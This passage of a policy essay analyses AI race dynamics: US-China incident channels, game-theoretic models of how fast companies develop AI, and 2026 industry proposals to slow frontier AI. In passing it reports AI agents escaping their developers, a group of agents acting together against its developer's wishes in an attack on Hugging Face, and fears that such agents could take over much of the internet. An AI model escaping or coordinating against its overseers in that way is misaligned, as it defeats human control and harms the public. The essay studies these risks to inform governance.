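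American sceptics have their own evidence of bad faith. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, the United States would be sharing safety methods with companies that are already taking its technology. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. To Beijing, that looks as if the United States is trying to hold China back while asking for its cooperation.

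The agreements may also change companies' behavior very little. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, and that China's foreign ministry in September dismissed calls to slow down. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. The developers who would learn of an escape first are not party to the talks.

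Some sceptics think that arms control is the wrong model even if both governments are sincere. Code is easy to copy, a harmless model can become dangerous after an upgrade, and a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would cover obsolete systems. A promise that outsiders cannot check may be worse than none if it persuades a government to lower its guard. In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps opposes restraint for a different reason. She argues that the long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities may be more dangerous than advanced AI itself, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Although her argument counts against delay, it supports contact between rivals, since exchanging information reduces that uncertainty.

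These objections are persuasive against large treaties, and they are good reasons for states to keep all their defences even if they have an incident channel. They are less persuasive against the channel itself, which does not require either side to stop spying, accept inspectors or share its best models. Critics are right that the channel will not slow the race, but warning a rival about escaped agents could be useful however fast the race moves.

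The record of unanswered calls is the most serious problem, because calls went unanswered at the kind of moment when the channel would be needed. Regular use might help. The American and Soviet navies made complaints routine by meeting every year. Similarly, duty officers who exchange a test message every day and report minor escapes every month would have less reason to treat a call as a political concession. But regular meetings did not guarantee restraint between the navies, and there is no evidence yet that China would keep an AI line open during a dispute over Taiwan.

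Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami. By then, each government could name the office that answers the line and have it send a test message. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about either side's models. If they cannot do this after three months, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence than the unanswered call in 1999.

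## How much risk remains when speed is left free

None of the safeguards described so far, for developers or for rival states, limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The case for them assumes that safety can be separated from speed. That may be wrong, because competitors might respond to better safeguards by moving faster, and because fast development might be dangerous in itself, however many tests each company runs. Some people in the AI industry therefore want a rule on speed that binds every competitor.

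### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Risk compensation does not always cancel out a safeguard. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident that year is 18%. A safeguard that halves the risk of each release cuts this to just under 10%. If the company feels safer and releases 15 models instead, the chance rises to 14%, which is still lower than without the safeguard. The company would have to more than double its releases to end up worse off.

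*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how a safeguard can have a much worse effect. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each turn, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning but also the greatest risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. States have a good reason to wait, because a state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without any danger.

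In one of the paper's examples, one state starts ahead and the two are only mildly hostile. Working through the model with the paper's numbers gives these results:

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
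| 16% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 6% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 6% |

Reducing the danger of the most powerful version of the technology from 22% to 16% makes the race about four times as dangerous, because both states now think that version is worth the risk. Further reductions make the race safer, since the states are already being as reckless as they can be. But even when that version's danger falls to 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was when both states were afraid to use it.

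Safer technology is therefore most likely to reduce total risk if competitors already use the most dangerous version. Bitter enemies are more likely to do this because they will take large risks to avoid losing, so a safeguard is less likely to backfire between them than between mild rivals.

AI companies probably resemble the last two rows of the table, because they already sell models close to the best they can build. A backfire is a greater danger with weapons that armed forces have so far been reluctant to use. The paper's example is fully autonomous weapons, which governments might deploy because of a modest improvement, even though serious risks remain.

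A governance floor can avoid this problem if it caps the level of risk as well as making the technology safer. In the example, a rule against using the most powerful version until its danger was very low would prevent the jump from 4% to 17%. But the model assumes that states learn at a fixed rate, so it cannot show whether safeguards would make them develop the technology faster.

### A model of development speed

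In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies that choose their own speed during a "takeoff". The takeoff begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, which trains stronger models, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. At this pace the takeoff lasts 18 months.

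The danger has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a certain ability in use, and it builds up every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every advance. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. The danger at any moment is:

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

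A year of safety research at the 5% level multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. Slowing down therefore helps, because companies know more by the time they build each new model, but it also adds risk, because they spend more months exposed to the models they already have. If companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only make things worse in Gan's main scenario. The case for a common rule on speed thus depends on companies using the extra time to learn.

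Arriving first brings a commercial advantage. If the three companies are level, each has a one in three chance of becoming the market leader, but a company with a one-year head start has a 55% chance. The danger over the whole takeoff adds up to a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers *H* by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

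Here *N* is the number of companies (3), and *r* is how much a company values finishing a month sooner (0.25%). *κ* is the strength of a head start (0.075 per month), and *π* is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner (one half). The first term is 0.75%. It includes *N* because a company that speeds up endangers all three companies but counts only its own loss. The second term, 7.5%, is the reward for getting ahead.

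The total accident risk is about 8.3%. If the three companies chose one speed together, they would accept a month's delay even if it reduced the risk by only 0.25%, because one of them would still win the prize.

Gan then makes every company spend more of its computing power on safety:

| Share spent on safety | Share spent on capability research when companies race | Chance of catastrophe when companies race | Chance of catastrophe with a common rule on speed |
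|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points, even though the companies race faster. If they had kept capability research at 50%, the chance would be about 46% under the model's formulas. Risk compensation therefore cancels only about a quarter of the benefit, but more than two thirds of the original risk remains.

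The common rule looks far better, but it would nearly halt capability research. With 5% spent on safety, companies would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. It is hard to imagine governments enforcing this. Gan also tests a milder rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%. A one-year slowdown would reduce the risk slightly more than a fivefold increase in safety spending. This comparison is more realistic, and it makes the floor look much more worthwhile.

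A single company achieves much less than the common rule. If one slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. By the model's formulas, the company that slowed down would also have only about a 1% chance of winning the prize, so its shareholders would probably not allow the slowdown.

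### How much to trust these numbers

The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. As a lower figure, Gan uses 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when companies race | 75% | 25% |
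| Chance of catastrophe with a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Reduction in *H* that a racing company requires for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |

A common rule still helps in the lower case, but it removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Many researchers would choose an even lower starting risk. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though these do not assume a rapid takeoff. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value for the advantage of arriving first makes the model's companies spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model cannot represent the kind of race it was built to study.

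It also leaves out several important things:

- **Revenue:** With 25% spent on safety, the racing companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave nothing for customers. Real companies need the income, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up.
- **Foreign competitors:** All three companies are subject to the same rule.
- **Changes of plan:** Each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up.
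- **Later dangers:** The danger ends once the takeoff is complete.
- **Most of the governance floor:** Safety is simply a share of computing power. Protection for staff who report danger uses almost none, yet it might prevent a disaster.

The model therefore explains well why companies that fear a catastrophe might still race, but 53.6% is not a usable estimate of the risk under a real governance floor. Its ranking of policies is more useful than its percentages, but even the ranking depends on how strict the common rule is.

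### When companies hold back without a rule

In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies that watch each other can hold back without any law, but only if the danger is great enough. Safety research improves steadily, at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while AI's capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time. Each company's progress raises its own profits at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*.

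In the simplest version, the danger has a constant rate *λ* once capabilities are ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on how large *λ* is:

| Danger | Condition | Outcome when the companies start level with safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Low | *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They cannot sustain restraint, so they race |
| Intermediate | *λ* between the two limits | They may race or hold back |
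| High | *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | They can sustain restraint, and constant racing is no longer stable |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. This example has no real-world units, but it illustrates how a safeguard could backfire. At a danger of 0.6, the companies might hold back. A safeguard that reduced the danger to 0.4 would leave racing as the only outcome, and the companies would face that danger indefinitely instead of avoiding it. But if the safeguard also sped up safety research to *g* = 0.7, the limits would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the companies could hold back again.

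This suggests that a governance floor should speed up safety research as well as limit the damage from accidents, for example through rules on sharing incident reports and test methods. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies can keep advancing while staying within safe limits.

In the intermediate range, neither company can end the race by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Restraint works only if each company expects its rival to slow down too, and expects that cheating would make the rival resume racing. Even then, the leader may prefer to keep racing if safety research is already far behind at the start.

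Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. Suppose rivals see a company's models only when it releases them, six months after it builds them. With *g* = 0.5, a company that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead of three months of top-speed progress before anyone could respond. In the intermediate range, companies therefore stop holding back if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to see new models before release. If the danger is high enough, companies can keep holding back however long the delay is, because racing is a bad choice even for a company that nobody is watching.

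The model assumes that both companies know exactly where the safe limit is. In reality they might disagree, and each would have a financial reason to believe that its own AI was still within the limit. The model also has only two companies, and a third that cared less about the danger could start the race again.

### The case for slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The AI Daily Brief, they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

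In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could work together against its developer's wishes. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

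His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

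Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes an extra year or two would be very useful now. Gan's model also depends on extra time being useful, which is a reason to ask companies how they would use the time before giving it to them.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The longer wait under the law fits the hockey example, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to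 accept it too.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick.

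Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A perplexity limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model a better agent without improving its text prediction. This is a serious problem because capable agents with poor judgement caused the July accident. A workable limit would probably need several measures, including tests of what models can do.

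The case for slowing down also applies to states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing is dangerous for the United States because it might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI. The paper also cites *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, for the point that spies could make any lead short-lived. If a rival can steal a model soon after its developer builds it, the developer has taken the risks of racing for only a brief advantage.

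### Objections to a common rule

Cheating is the most obvious problem. In Gan's model, every company would gain by secretly speeding up after the others had slowed down. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Evaluators inside a company could check its computing records and unreleased models. Such checks would work much better on a few large American companies than on a secret government project in another country.

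China is a harder problem. If a common rule applied only to American companies, they would keep their lead over China only if the delay was shorter than that lead. Anthropic wants the United States to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could cover Gan's one-year delay but not the 51-month delay of the stricter rule. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly concludes that a pause Anthropic proposed earlier would require both the United States and China to take part.

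Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race towards superintelligence, so American restraint might avoid provoking it. That is possible, but China's government has dismissed calls to slow down, and its intentions could change faster than American companies could regain a lost lead. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His position is consistent as long as the slowdown is short, but it means a rule without China could remove only part of the risk.

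Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Gan notes that US guidance treats some joint work on standards more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Gan would also distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, though companies could use the same meetings for both. A law imposing the limit on every company would be safer than a private agreement, since companies would not have to negotiate with each other.

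Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their position. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's support for mandatory testing would renew this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

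A company's financial interest is a good reason not to let it write the rule, though it does not show that the company's proposal is wrong. The form of the rule also matters. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead, whereas a limit on how capable any model may be would stop the leader first and let smaller companies catch up. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a capability limit, although small companies might struggle to afford the safeguards needed to pass each limit.

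### Does a floor delay a common rule?

Some supporters of a slowdown might oppose a governance floor because it could make people feel safe enough to stop there. Rendall and colleagues think decades without nuclear war have led to complacency, and they worry that apparent success in controlling AI could have the same effect on governments and companies. The White House Accord could contribute to this. It lets politicians and companies say they have acted on safety, but in Gan's model it does nothing to slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Making the Accord's audits compulsory would not change that.

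There is little sign of complacency so far. Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit and OpenAI's proposal for capability limits both came two months after the Accord. But these are only proposals, and the companies behind them have continued to release stronger models. The evidence from the Cold War is slightly better. The hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on the first major limits on nuclear weapons in 1972. The earlier measures may not have helped, though, since better relations could explain all three.

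A floor can also provide the transparency needed to enforce a common speed limit, which requires knowing what models companies have built and how much computing power they spend on improving them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking compliance with any speed limit, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports using them for the same reason. A reliable way to halt training would help enforce a limit as well as stop an accident.

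Whether a floor prepares for a common rule therefore depends on what it requires companies to reveal. Safety audits can leave out how fast a company is moving, and under the Accord each company negotiates how much its auditor may see. The floor already includes tests before staff use, which would show a regulator how capable each company's newest models are. At modest cost, a government could also make companies report how they divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Competitors would not need to see this information, but a regulator could use it to tell whether the race was speeding up and to enforce any limit Congress passed.
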